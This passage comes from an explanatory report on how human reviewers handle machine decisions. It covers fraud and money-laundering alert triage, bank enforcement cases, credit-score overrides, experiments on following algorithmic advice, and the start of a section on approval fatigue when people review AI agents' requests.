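| Whether each answer was right | Searching or classifying | More misses |
| That targets are rare, but not whether each answer was right | Searching or classifying | More misses |
| Neither | Sorting items along a continuous scale, such as colour | The category widens |
| Neither | Judging medical images or road hazards | Little reliable change |

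The last row is the least settled. In a large online study of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next* found the low-prevalence effect when people received feedback. Without feedback, the effect reversed slightly, but not to a statistically significant degree. The same study found that after people completed a set of images with few targets and with feedback, they remained stricter in the next set. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, also examines the role of feedback in determining which of the two effects occurs.

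Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with feedback after every answer may exaggerate the low-prevalence effect in real jobs, because most workplaces give reviewers less feedback. But an insurer's doctor whose employer has said that the software is 99% accurate knows that errors are rare even without feedback, so we should expect more misses. Concept change is more likely in a moderator who applies a vague rule and seldom hears whether the answer was right. Fraud analysts may learn from the work itself that fraud is rare, because nearly every alert they investigate turns out to be harmless.

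## Fraud and money-laundering alerts: triage when nearly every alert is false

Banks check their customers' transactions for signs of money laundering because the law requires it. Online retailers check for card fraud because they lose the goods when they miss it. In both cases, software raises an alert and a person decides what to do about it. Most alerts are false, so analysts get used to dismissing them. An analyst in a hurry therefore tends to override the software, whereas an insurer's doctor or a job-centre counsellor in a hurry tends to accept its output.

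### From transaction to report

A bank's monitoring software checks transactions against rules (for example, flag several cash deposits just under $10,000 within a week) or scores them with a statistical model. A match or a high score produces an alert, which goes to a first-level analyst. According to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a paper on anti-money-laundering (AML) work, the analyst can close the alert as harmless, keep monitoring the customer, or escalate it to an investigator. If the investigator cannot explain the activity either, the bank must notify the national financial intelligence unit, as *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) describes.

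In the United States that unit is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, and the notification is a suspicious activity report (SAR). A bank generally has 30 days to file one after it first detects the facts. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), the bank needs only "reason to suspect" a transaction of $5,000 or more.

Card fraud teams work faster. At one large online retailer, software gives each purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. It approves the 82% of purchases that score below 500 and rejects the 3% that score above 617. Analysts get most of the rest and can approve a purchase, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

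The machine's errors here are the false alerts, and analysts correct them by closing them. Analysts close nearly all false alerts, so the catch rate is high even if nobody reads them. Carelessness shows up instead in the false override rate, which rises when analysts close genuine alerts.

### Why a better detector barely helps

Suppose that 0.1% of a million transactions are suspicious, and that the software flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The number of alerts is

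1,000 × 0.90 + 999,000 × 0.02 = 900 + 19,980 = 20,880

and 19,980 of them, or 95.7%, are false. Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let π be the share of all transactions that are suspicious, s the share of suspicious transactions that the software flags, and w the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Then

false-alert share = (1 − π)·w / (π·s + (1 − π)·w)

This software is 45 times as likely to flag a suspicious transaction as a harmless one. But harmless transactions outnumber suspicious ones by 999 to 1, so false alerts outnumber genuine ones by about 22 to 1.

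| Suspicious transactions flagged | Harmless transactions flagged | Alerts per million transactions | False-alert share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 20,880 | 95.7% |
| 100% | 2% | 20,980 | 95.2% |
| 90% | 1% | 10,890 | 91.7% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 2,898 | 68.9% |
| 90% | 0.09% | 1,799 | 50.0% |

If the software caught every suspicious transaction, the share of alerts that are false would fall by only half a percentage point. Halving the number of false alerts would halve the analysts' work, but more than nine alerts in ten would still be false. For half of the alerts to be genuine, the software would have to flag fewer than one in a thousand harmless transactions. A bank can reduce false alerts by raising the alert threshold, but it will then miss more suspicious transactions.

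Test results can look far better than this because researchers often use data in which suspicious cases are common. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) uses synthetic data in which 20% of accounts are suspicious. One model finds 60% of these and wrongly flags 15% of the other accounts, so half of its alerts are genuine. The paper contrasts this with one in twenty in current practice. If only 0.1% of accounts were suspicious, 99.6% of the same model's alerts would be false. The paper cautions that a smaller share of alerts would be genuine in production.

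With so many false alerts, an analyst can score well on ordinary performance measures without reading any of them. Someone who closed all 20,880 alerts unread would be right 95.7% of the time. They would correctly dismiss 19,980 false alerts and wrongly dismiss 900 genuine ones, so net error correction would be strongly positive even though they missed every genuine case. Closing everything is worse than escalating everything only if a missed genuine alert does more than about 22 times the harm of an unnecessary investigation. Even a perfect analyst would close 95.7% of the alerts.

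### Where the 95% figure comes from

People in the field often repeat that 90 to 95% or more of money-laundering alerts are false. The quantum computing paper gives "above 95%" as an industry estimate. One of the firmest sources is the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large US banks by their trade association. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or about one for every 25 alerts. If each SAR came from a single alert, 96% of the alerts led to no report.

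That calculation is approximate. An investigator can combine several alerts in one SAR, which would make the true share of false alerts lower than 96%. Other SARs start with a tip from a branch employee rather than an alert, which would make it higher. The association also published the survey to support its case that the reporting rules were outdated.

In 2018 federal prosecutors charged the parent company of U.S. Bank over its weak monitoring, and the bank reviewed six months of transactions that it should have examined. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) reports that this review produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 suspicious activity reports (SARs). If each SAR came from a single alert, 91% of the alerts led to no report.

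Both figures therefore support the usual range for large US banks, if "false" means that the bank didn't file a report. Neither shows that the unreported alerts were harmless. The figures depend on the judgement of the banks' own staff, so if analysts close genuine alerts without reading them, the measured share of false alerts rises. The bank may then conclude that its alerts are even less worth reading.

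The share also varies widely with what the software looks for and where the bank sets the threshold. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes software that looks only for money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. In one month of use at a financial institution with three full-time analysts, over 89% of its alerts were productive, up from 61% under the older rules, and the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. Part of the rise in the productive share may not reflect better detection, because the new system also gave analysts a written explanation of why each account looked risky. If "productive" means that an analyst confirmed the alert, persuasive explanations could have raised the share by leading analysts to confirm more alerts.

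### Alerts that nobody reviewed

The banks in the 2017 survey employed over 14,000 people on money-laundering compliance. Divided equally, the alerts come to about 1,140 per employee a year, or five per working day. Many of these employees presumably did other work, so the analysts who handled alerts had more than five a day to review.

U.S. Bank dealt with a staff shortage by generating fewer alerts. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), it capped the output of the six monitoring rules that raised the most alerts so that it could employ fewer investigators. In 2012, it had about 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets. Another setting stopped an account from raising a second alert within 90 days, however suspicious its activity. A limited check of three rules found that this setting alone had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that would have been productive.

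Some of the alerts the system did generate also went unread. In a June 2013 review of wire transfers, more than 57,000 customers (possibly including duplicates) had set off alerts, and the bank had examined fewer than 100 of them.

U.S. Bank knew from its own tests that its alert caps were excluding suspicious transactions. Staff investigated samples of transactions just below the alert thresholds, and in the year to November 2011 an average of 50% of these led to a SAR, with a range of 25 to 80% across the tests, according to prosecutors. If half of the transactions just below a threshold deserve a report, the threshold is much too high. Employees asked for lower thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead.

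TD Bank let alerts wait and considered shortening the reviews. FinCEN found that in 2018 the bank had a backlog of over 70,000 alerts and handled less than 60% of them within its own time limits. When a senior executive raised concerns in 2019, the global head of AML replied in part with a plan to "identify opportunities to scale back review or investigative rigor". The bank also hired contractors, whose work some employees described as "sub-par, shoddy, and incompetent". TD admitted the facts in its related plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings.

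Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, saw its backlog of alerts grow from 18,000 in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020, according to BankersOnline, a website for bank compliance staff. New York's financial regulator, NYDFS (2025), found that the backlog helped create a high-risk environment that criminals could exploit. The law firm Willkie (2025) notes that Block filed some suspicious activity reports more than a year after the original alert.

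In these cases, the authorities mainly describe alerts that no analyst looked at and don't document analysts closing alerts in bulk. TD's plan to reduce rigour comes closest to rubber-stamping, but FinCEN doesn't report how many genuine alerts analysts closed as a result. For the launderer, a suppressed alert has the same result as one an analyst closes unread, but the suppressed alert is harder for an auditor to find because it never appears in the closure rate.

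### Why analysts seldom learn whether they were right

An analyst who wrongly approves a charge on a stolen card will often find out, because the real owner disputes it. If the analyst wrongly declines a purchase, the customer may shop elsewhere. Money laundering provides even less feedback, since a successful launderer has no reason to complain and the bank may lose nothing. Unless someone re-examines the closed alert or the police later contact the bank, the analyst will keep believing it was harmless.

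Filing a SAR seldom settles the question either. Banks in the 2017 survey that tracked follow-up by law enforcement reported it for a median of 4% of SARs. Investigators can search the database without contacting the bank, so an analyst who hears nothing can't tell whether the report was useful. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* points out that evaluators largely judge a SAR by what they can see when the bank files it, such as clear writing and a complete account of who did what. An analyst can therefore get good marks for a well-written report about an innocent customer.

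The government also lacks good data on what the reports achieve. In *Bank Secrecy Act*, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, recommends that the Justice Department find a way to collect better data on how these reports are used.

The figures that suggest the reports are useful mostly don't measure what share of filings help an investigation, which is what an analyst would need to know. According to ABA Banking Journal, more than 87% of the investigations that the US tax authority's criminal division recommended for prosecution over two years had a related bank filing. But banks filed 4.7 million SARs and 20.5 million routine reports of large cash transactions in fiscal 2024. With that many filings, most serious financial suspects would probably have at least one, even if nearly all filings were useless.

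### Defensive filing

The opposite of closing alerts by reflex is defensive filing, which means reporting a customer mainly to protect the bank from criticism. An analyst who files without a proper examination is rubber-stamping in the usual sense of accepting the machine's output.

The incentive exists because a bank that fails to report a launderer may pay a large fine, while one that reports an innocent customer usually pays only for the staff time. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* cites a Bank Policy Institute survey in which banks spent an average of 21.41 hours on each SAR, ten times FinCEN's estimate. At an assumed $60 an hour, that is about $1,285. U.S. Bank and its parent agreed to pay $598 million in their settlements with prosecutors and FinCEN, or about $282,000 for each of the 2,121 SARs from the look-back. On those numbers,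 filing is cheaper on average if there is even a 0.5% chance that a regulator would later fault the bank for not filing.

This overstates the incentive, because the authorities were also punishing the bank for years of understaffing and for deceiving its regulator. An honest mistake about one customer would rarely cost close to $282,000. But even if the fine were a tenth as large, filing would still pay at a 5% chance.

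There is less evidence on how common defensive filing is. In Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, a lawyer at the firm recalls that many SARs concerned cash activity or conduct that was unusual but lawful, and that some didn't warrant a report at all. The article gives no count. The 4% follow-up rate fits this account, but it would also fit if banks were reporting honest suspicions and the police lacked the staff to pursue them.

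Both reflexes can occur in the same bank. A first-level analyst with a long queue has a reason to close alerts quickly, while an investigator whose name goes on the final decision has a reason to file. AI may make defensive filing more common by making reports faster to write. Thomson Reuters warns that AI agents could produce a surge in SARs that adds more noise than usable intelligence.

### Experiments with professional fraud analysts

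Two experiments at the online retailer tested how seeing the software's score affects analysts. The same three professional analysts took part in both, reviewing past purchases whose outcomes the researchers knew. All the purchases had mid-range scores, where the software was least certain.

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues first showed the analysts only the details of each purchase, then added the score, and finally added an explanation of the score. Each explanation listed the six features that had moved the score most, such as the shipping address, and marked those that raised the risk in red and those that lowered it in green. The researchers compared three common methods of generating these explanations. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues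 repeated the experiment with larger samples and new purchases for each analyst, and let the analysts escalate difficult cases. They also used the real fraud rate of 15% instead of the 50% used by Jesus and colleagues.

| Experiment | What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate purchases declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, 50% fraud | Purchase details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
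| 2021, 50% fraud | Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| 2021, 50% fraud | Details, score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 25.6–31.1% | 10.1–12.7% | 43.0–50.3 s |
| 2022, 15% fraud | Purchase details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79.2 s |
| 2022, 15% fraud | Details and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51.3 s |
| 2022, 15% fraud | Details, score and explanation | 80.9–83.2% | 38.4–40.5% | 8.0–12.1% | 57.7–67.3 s |

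The score made analysts faster in both experiments, but accuracy fell in the first and rose in the second. The second experiment is the better guide to the real job. In the first, half of the purchases were fraudulent, yet analysts approved 77% of all purchases, probably because they expected fraud to be as rare as usual. The fall in accuracy was also only weakly significant (p = 0.08), with 200 purchases in each condition.

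Despite the higher accuracy in the second experiment, analysts in every condition were right less often than if they had approved every purchase. With a fraud rate of 15%, approving everything would have been right 85% of the time. Seeing the score led analysts to decline fewer legitimate purchases, but they still missed about half of the fraud.

Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured the money lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. They set the cost of a missed fraud at three times the purchase price. They set the cost of a wrongly declined purchase at 0.8 times the price, because the customer may not return. The loss was 9.5% without the score and 8.9% with it, not a significant difference. Approving everything would lose about 13% if all purchases had the same price, so the analysts were doing useful work with or without the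 score.

Most of the time saved came from fewer escalations. Amarasinghe and colleagues added 600 seconds for each escalated purchase to represent a senior colleague's work. Escalations fell from 5.9% to 2.2% of purchases once analysts could see the score, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per purchase. The analysts' own decisions became only about six seconds faster, so there is little sign that they stopped reading the details.

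The explanations brought no measurable benefit in the second experiment. Analysts took longer with them and caught a smaller share of the fraud, though this drop wasn't statistically significant with only about 75 fraudulent purchases in each condition. Analysts performed about as well when the researchers replaced the real explanations with random features, or with irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the time of purchase. But the real explanations made analysts feel more certain: they said they were sure of 12% of their decisions without the score, 24% with the score, and up to 36% with both the score and an explanation.

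Only three people took part, and they went through the conditions in the same order, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the differences. Neither experiment separated out the purchases with misleading scores, so we don't know how often analysts followed a wrong score.

### Automating the first look

If nearly every alert is false, banks have a reason to let software close the easy ones. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* cites a 2024 study that described the move from rules to machine learning as more aspiration than reality. But researchers have since published several systems for first-level triage.

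*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) illustrates how much a machine-learning model could reduce analysts' workload. At one hypothetical transaction volume, simple rules would raise about 533,000 alerts a day. If each alert takes 20 minutes to review, as the paper assumes, and each analyst has six productive hours a day, reviewing them all would take nearly 30,000 analysts. A model set to flag only the most suspicious transactions would raise about 255 alerts a day, which 14 analysts could handle. The paper acknowledges that such a model would miss most of the laundering, so analysts would never review those cases.

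In *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery*, Palma, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well software and human reviewers at Meta recognised business advertising accounts that criminals had taken over. They used a sample of 397 difficult cases that experts had already judged. In one setup, an AI agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2025, to gather evidence and reach a verdict. In another, the agent gathered the evidence, and a separate set of rules learned from the experts' decisions determined the verdict.

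| Reviewer | Hijacked accounts found | Share of its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, outsourced human reviewers | 52% | 51% |
| AI agent alone | 92% | 25% |
| AI agent with learned rules | 66% | 45% |

The agent alone found nearly all of the hijacked accounts but raised three false alarms for every correct one. Adding the rules removed 97 of its 138 false alarms but also lost 13 of the hijacked accounts it had found. On a combined measure of accuracy, the agent with the rules was indistinguishable from the human reviewers, who missed about half of the hijacked accounts. These cases were hard enough that the humans' misses aren't evidence of rubber-stamping, but a company that replaced these reviewers with the combined system would not clearly lose accuracy.

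Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, asks how much evidence a company needs before it lets software decide alone. The method divides transactions by risk score into those the software would approve, those it would block and those in between, which go to analysts. People audit a random sample of all three groups. Once the audited cases' true outcomes are known, the method calculates an upper limit on the current error rate in each automated group. It adds an allowance for the age of the evidence, because fraudsters may have changed their methods since the audit. If the total for a group is within the company's risk limit, the software may decide that group's cases. Otherwise, they go back to the analysts.

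The strictness of the risk limit largely determines how many audits this takes. If the audits find no errors at all, the number needed is

n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − (α − ρ))

rounded up, where α is the highest acceptable error rate, ρ is the allowance for old evidence, and δ is the acceptable chance of wrongly authorising the software. With α at 2%, δ at 5% and fresh evidence, 149 clean audits are enough. If old evidence uses up half of the limit, the number rises to 299. With a limit of 0.1% and fresh evidence, it is 2,995. In practice the method needs more, because it tests many thresholds and dates at once.

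Deng tested the method on three public datasets covering online payments, card transactions and Bitcoin. In tests that assumed fraud patterns don't change, the method authorised the software to decide 84%, 67% and 81% of cases respectively. People still had to review 24%, 46% and 43% of cases, including audits of automated decisions. For online payments, the total workload was lowest, at 23% of cases, with an audit rate of 10%. Auditing only 5% raised it to 27% because the software was authorised to decide fewer cases, and auditing 30% raised it to 38% because of the extra audits.

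The software may decide 84% of online payments if the company assumes the error rate stays constant, but only about 5% if it assumes the rate could rise each day by 2.5% of the risk limit.

Approved payments can also contain a large share of all the fraud even when their error rate is low. In the online payment data, about 1.4% of the automatically approved payments were fraudulent, below the 2% limit. But fraud made up only 3.7% of all payments, so the software would have approved roughly a third of all the fraud, and the audits would have caught only some of it.

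Deng simulated the audits using labels already in the datasets, so no analyst reviewed anything. The guarantee depends on auditors establishing the true outcome in each case. If they approved the software's decisions without checking them, the company would record few errors and give the software more authority.

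## Credit decisions: how often lenders overrule the score, and with what result

Lenders sort loan applications much as the online retailer sorted its purchases. Software gives each applicant a credit score, which estimates how likely they are to repay. A lender might automatically approve applicants well above a cutoff, refuse those well below it, and send those near it to a loan officer or underwriter. *Automated Loan Decisioning*, an article from the software vendor dotData, calls these groups the green, red and yellow queues.

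The cutoff depends on what the lender stands to gain and lose. If G is the profit on a loan that the borrower repays, L the loss on one that defaults, and d the chance of default, lending pays when

(1 − d)·G > d·L

or, rearranged, when d is below G/(G + L). With a profit of €1,000 and a loss of €9,000, the lender should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 10%. An applicant at 9% brings an expected profit of €100 and one at 11% an expected loss of €100. If the score is all anyone knows, it hardly matters what the underwriter decides about either of them. Reviewing the band by hand is worthwhile only if the underwriter learns something the score missed, such as a new job or a pending lawsuit.

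An underwriter can override the score by approving an applicant below the cutoff (a low-side override) or by refusing one above it (a high-side override). Judging whether such decisions are good requires many loans, because one in twenty applicants with a 5% risk of default will default even if approving all of them was right.

### Why a low override rate may be policy

Many employers limit how far their staff can depart from the score. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied companies that buy credit scores for their business customers. Some had to follow the recommended credit limit strictly, while others could depart from it a little, or further with a senior manager's approval.

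A cap on overrides also limits the share of errors an underwriter can catch, however careful they are. Someone who saw only the low override rate might suspect the underwriter of inattention.

Lenders have reasons for such caps, because underwriters may have interests of their own. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (*Rise of the Machines*, 2021) studied a large US car lender that randomly assigned about two million applications to an automated system or human underwriters, which led to some 140,000 loans. The automated system's loans earned 10.2% more profit each than the underwriters' loans and were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default.

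The gap was widest where underwriters had the most to gain from bending the rules. The lender competed with others for each loan, and it required an exception and a higher interest rate if a high-risk borrower wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters could therefore compete for risky borrowers by offering loans just below that limit. After three years, the machine's loans in this range had a default rate eight percentage points lower than the humans'.

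The underwriters also did worse than the algorithm on complex loans. On simple, low-risk ones, the two performed about equally well, according to the later journal version of *Rise of the Machines*. The result for complex loans counts against the usual argument for manual review. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, makes that argument when it calls human judgement indispensable in ambiguous credit cases.

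But the underwriters in this experiment were not reviewing the machine's recommendations. People who decide worse than a machine overall can still improve its results if they intervene only where they know more. The profit figures are also per loan, so they don't show which side earned more in total. A model trained on past loans may also do worse after a sudden change in the economy. *When Models Fail* uses the COVID-19 pandemic to examine whether this is one reason lenders differ so much in how far they automate.

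### Changing the inputs until the score passes

Loan officers at one major European bank could not override the score, so an override log would have shown a rate of zero. But they could change the applicant's details and run the score again. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, found 442,255 scoring attempts for 242,011 consumer loan applications between 2008 and 2010. The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt for each application. One risk management system archived them all, but most officers didn't know this.

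In one case from May 2009, a customer with €23,000 of debts applied for €4,000 and received a rating of 12, one notch too poor for approval. The officer raised the customer's recorded monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950 and cut the recorded debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then raised the debts to €19,000, which made it fail again, changed them back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

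Officers could earn a bonus of up to a quarter of their salary, based on the volume and terms of their loans but not on whether customers repaid. In January 2009 the bank tightened its cutoff from a rating of 14 to 11 and left the officers' targets unchanged. Applications that first received a 12, which would have passed under the old cutoff, then went through an average of 2.76 scoring attempts, 0.83 more than before the change.

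Repeated scoring predicted default at both the old and new cutoffs, which it shouldn't have done if all the extra attempts were honest corrections. Among loans approved right at the new cutoff, 7.8% defaulted within a year if the officer had run the score once or twice, and 10.1% if the officer had run it more often. At the old cutoff, the figures were 7.1% and 12.2%. Berg and colleagues found no significant difference in the other rating classes, where officers didn't need to raise the score to get an application approved. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), describes the manipulation as widespread.

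These officers were in effect making low-side overrides, much as Polish counsellors could influence a jobseeker's profile by choosing different answers. A ban on overrides may therefore only shift them to a part of the process that the lender doesn't check.

### When lenders get more room to disagree

Costello and colleagues tested the opposite policy. The 428 lenders in their study were suppliers that let business customers pay later. A company called Credit2B gave them a score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. From 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders could drag a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit. The slider also changed the credit report, so a lender could disagree with the recommendation and still have the document that its own approval process required.

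Before the slider was introduced, lenders already departed from the recommendations by 62% on average. With the slider, this gap grew by 18% more than in the control group. Total lending didn't change, so lenders were moving credit between customers, making many small cuts and fewer, larger increases.

Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among lenders with the slider than among those without it. The improvement came mainly from private firms with no social media accounts, presumably the firms on which the model had the least data. Payment got worse where many suppliers competed for the same customer. Lenders may have accepted that risk to win business, since their orders grew 68% more than the control group's. That is a surprisingly large effect for a tool that left total credit unchanged. *Machine plus man* (2020), the published version, also reports lower credit risk and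 higher orders.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The system didn't save slider adjustments, so the researchers inferred use of the slider from the amounts lent. They followed payments for only two months and had not registered in advance which groups of customers they would compare. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Still, the random assignment makes this good evidence that some lenders had been following recommendations they could have improved on, at least partly because disagreeing was difficult.

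The car underwriters and these suppliers probably got different results because of what they knew. A supplier deals with its customers repeatedly and may hear about their plans, while an underwriter at a national car lender works mostly from a file. A study of a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, fits this explanation. The lender relied on people alone until 2020, on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and since then on loan officers who decide with an AI recommendation, according to the slides *The value of Man in AI and Man*. The accompanying paper, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), reports that officers add more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they use more soft information, meaning impressions and facts that don't fit into a standard form. They add less when their own interests conflict with the lender's.

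### Refused applicants leave no evidence

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem because the decision determines which cases have a known outcome.

| Score's recommendation | Underwriter's decision | Does the lender see whether the applicant repays? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Accepts it | Yes |
| Approve | Overrides it and refuses | No |
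| Refuse | Accepts it | No |
| Refuse | Overrides it and approves | Yes |

Even without a quota, underwriters have a reason to let refusals stand. They may have to explain a default a year after approving someone below the cutoff, but they will not have to explain a mistaken refusal unless the applicant complains.

The missing outcomes also distort any estimate of how good the overrides are. Suppose a score rejects 300 applicants, an underwriter approves 20 of them, and 19 repay. The underwriter presumably chose the most promising 20, so their repayment doesn't show whether the other 280 rejections were right. Costello and colleagues partly avoided the problem because their lenders mostly changed the size of a credit limit, so there was still a balance to observe.

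A lender could measure its wrong refusals by approving a random sample of applicants below the cutoff. With the profit and loss assumed earlier, 200 such loans with an average default risk of 20% would lose about €200,000, which may be why lenders are reluctant to try. Most of the 200 would repay even if refusing them had been the right decision, so the lender would have to look for identifiable groups whose default rate turned out to be below 10%.

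Records from other lenders can help if a refused applicant borrows elsewhere. They contain nothing about people whom every lender refused.

### Can people tell when a score is wrong?

Experiments can use old cases with known outcomes, though for loans this still means cases that a lender once approved. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, recruited 732 people online to estimate the chance that borrowers would default. Another 1,156 estimated the chance that defendants released before trial would be rearrested or miss their court date. Each person judged 40 cases. For each case they received an accuracy score of

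1 − (estimate − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a default or violation and 0 otherwise. A confident correct answer earns 1, a confident wrong one earns 0, and higher scores brought higher pay.

| What participants saw | Loans | Pretrial release |
|---|---|---|
| Case details only | 0.757 | 0.750 |
| Details and the model's estimate | 0.802 | 0.774 |
| Details first, then the estimate after a first answer | 0.813 | 0.782 |
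| Details and estimate, then the true outcome after each case | 0.779 | 0.751 |
| Model alone | 0.823 | 0.803 |

The model's estimate usually helped people, but they did not beat the model under any of these arrangements. They did worse when they were told the outcomes, because many began to answer 0% or 100%.

People were also poor at recognising the model's errors. Green and Chen checked whether people relied on the model more when its estimate was closer to the outcome. They did so in only one of ten combinations of task and display, which was loans shown with an explanation of the estimate. In three of the pretrial combinations, people relied on the model more when its estimate was further off. Their confidence did not indicate their accuracy either.

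This was a hard test, because neither model was very good. About 26% of the sampled loans defaulted, so someone who answered 30% for every borrower would have scored about 0.81, slightly more than people who saw both the details and the model's estimate. Much of the measured error was also luck. An estimate of a 10% chance of default scores badly if the borrower defaults, even if it was the best anyone could have made. The participants were also laypeople, whereas real judges have often overruled such scores when the recommendation was release.

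Participants often departed from the model's estimate rather than rubber-stamping it, and they were more accurate under the arrangements in which they matched it more often. In the pretrial task, their departures also differed by the defendant's race. When the model's estimate was higher than the one people usually gave, they moved about half of the way toward it for Black defendants but only 12% of the way for white defendants.

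The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants. The bankers earned money according to how much their chosen applicant had paid back in a lending game, and the human resources workers according to how many sums theirs had solved. Some participants decided alone, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had.

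Participants followed the fair and the discriminatory AI equally often. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The equal rates do not suggest rubber-stamping, because participants followed the advice only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice.

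The advice still changed who got chosen. People deciding alone slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. Bias towards Germans persisted even with the fair AI. In interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An organisation that relies on reviewers to remove a model's bias would therefore need to check the pattern of final decisions, since a high rate of disagreement with the model doesn't mean the bias is gone.

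### How often lenders accept by default

The field evidence for rubber-stamping in lending is indirect. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a bank that began paying some loan officers by the volume they lent. Those officers made 31% more loans and gave more weight to the facts on the application form. Their approved borrowers looked no riskier on paper, but the default rate rose by 24%, apparently because officers overlooked unfavourable signs that the form didn't capture. This is similar to approving any applicant whose numbers are good enough, although the officers were not reviewing a machine's decision.

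Tian Lu, a researcher at Arizona State University, tested this more directly in a field experiment described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question AI recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. If encouragement was enough to improve their decisions, they had probably been accepting some recommendations they could have corrected.

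Public figures on review times are scarce. dotData estimates that an underwriter can handle 80 to 120 applications a month, or one every 80 minutes to two hours in a 160-hour month. That is far more time than a content moderator gets, but it is a vendor's estimate, and it doesn't show how much of that time an underwriter spends questioning the score. At the European bank, loans defaulted more often when officers had spent less time on each scoring attempt. Berg and colleagues take the short attempts as a sign that officers were adjusting numbers without checking them. Nobody has published comparable data on officers who simply agreed with the score, so it is unknown how often they agree without reading the file.

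## Why repeated approval requests stop being read

An underwriter may see only a few loan files a day, but someone using an AI agent can face dozens of approval requests during one task, many of them nearly identical. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of the 21 agent systems it examined ask for approval while the agent works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that such repeated requests lead to approval fatigue.

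Users may approve requests quickly because they are tired, as the term "approval fatigue" suggests, but at least three other processes have the same effect, and rest doesn't fix all of them.

### Four explanations for the same click

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that keeps repeating, such as a ticking clock. The response recovers after a period without the stimulus (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2008, *Habituation Revisited*). *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains that the brain stores a model of what it has seen and responds less to anything that matches, without the person noticing. A new stimulus brings the response back only if it is different enough. In an experiment by Sharpless and Jasper, sleeping cats that had stopped reacting to a 500-hertz tone also ignored one at 600 hertz but were roused by one at 1,000 hertz.

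Vigilance decrement is a decline in detection the longer a person keeps watch. In 1948 Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and 26% in the second. Fatigue from effort depends instead on how much demanding work a person has done, on any task. A reviewer coming from a hard meeting could be tired before opening a queue of requests, but the vigilance decrement would begin only once they started the queue.

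Learned trust is a conclusion from experience. Suppose a user starts with no idea how often requests are harmful, treats every rate as equally likely, and then sees n harmless requests in a row. The estimated chance that the next one is harmful is

1/(n + 2)

By Laplace's rule of succession, a user who has seen only harmless requests would estimate a 10% chance that the next one is harmful after 8 requests, and a 1% chance after 98. If reading a request takes 20 seconds and reveals 80% of the harmful ones, finding one harmful request takes an average of about four minutes of reading at 10% and 42 minutes at 1%. Reading less may then be a sensible decision. But a user who approves a harmful request unread, and sees no damage, will count it as another harmless one.

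The four explanations make different predictions:

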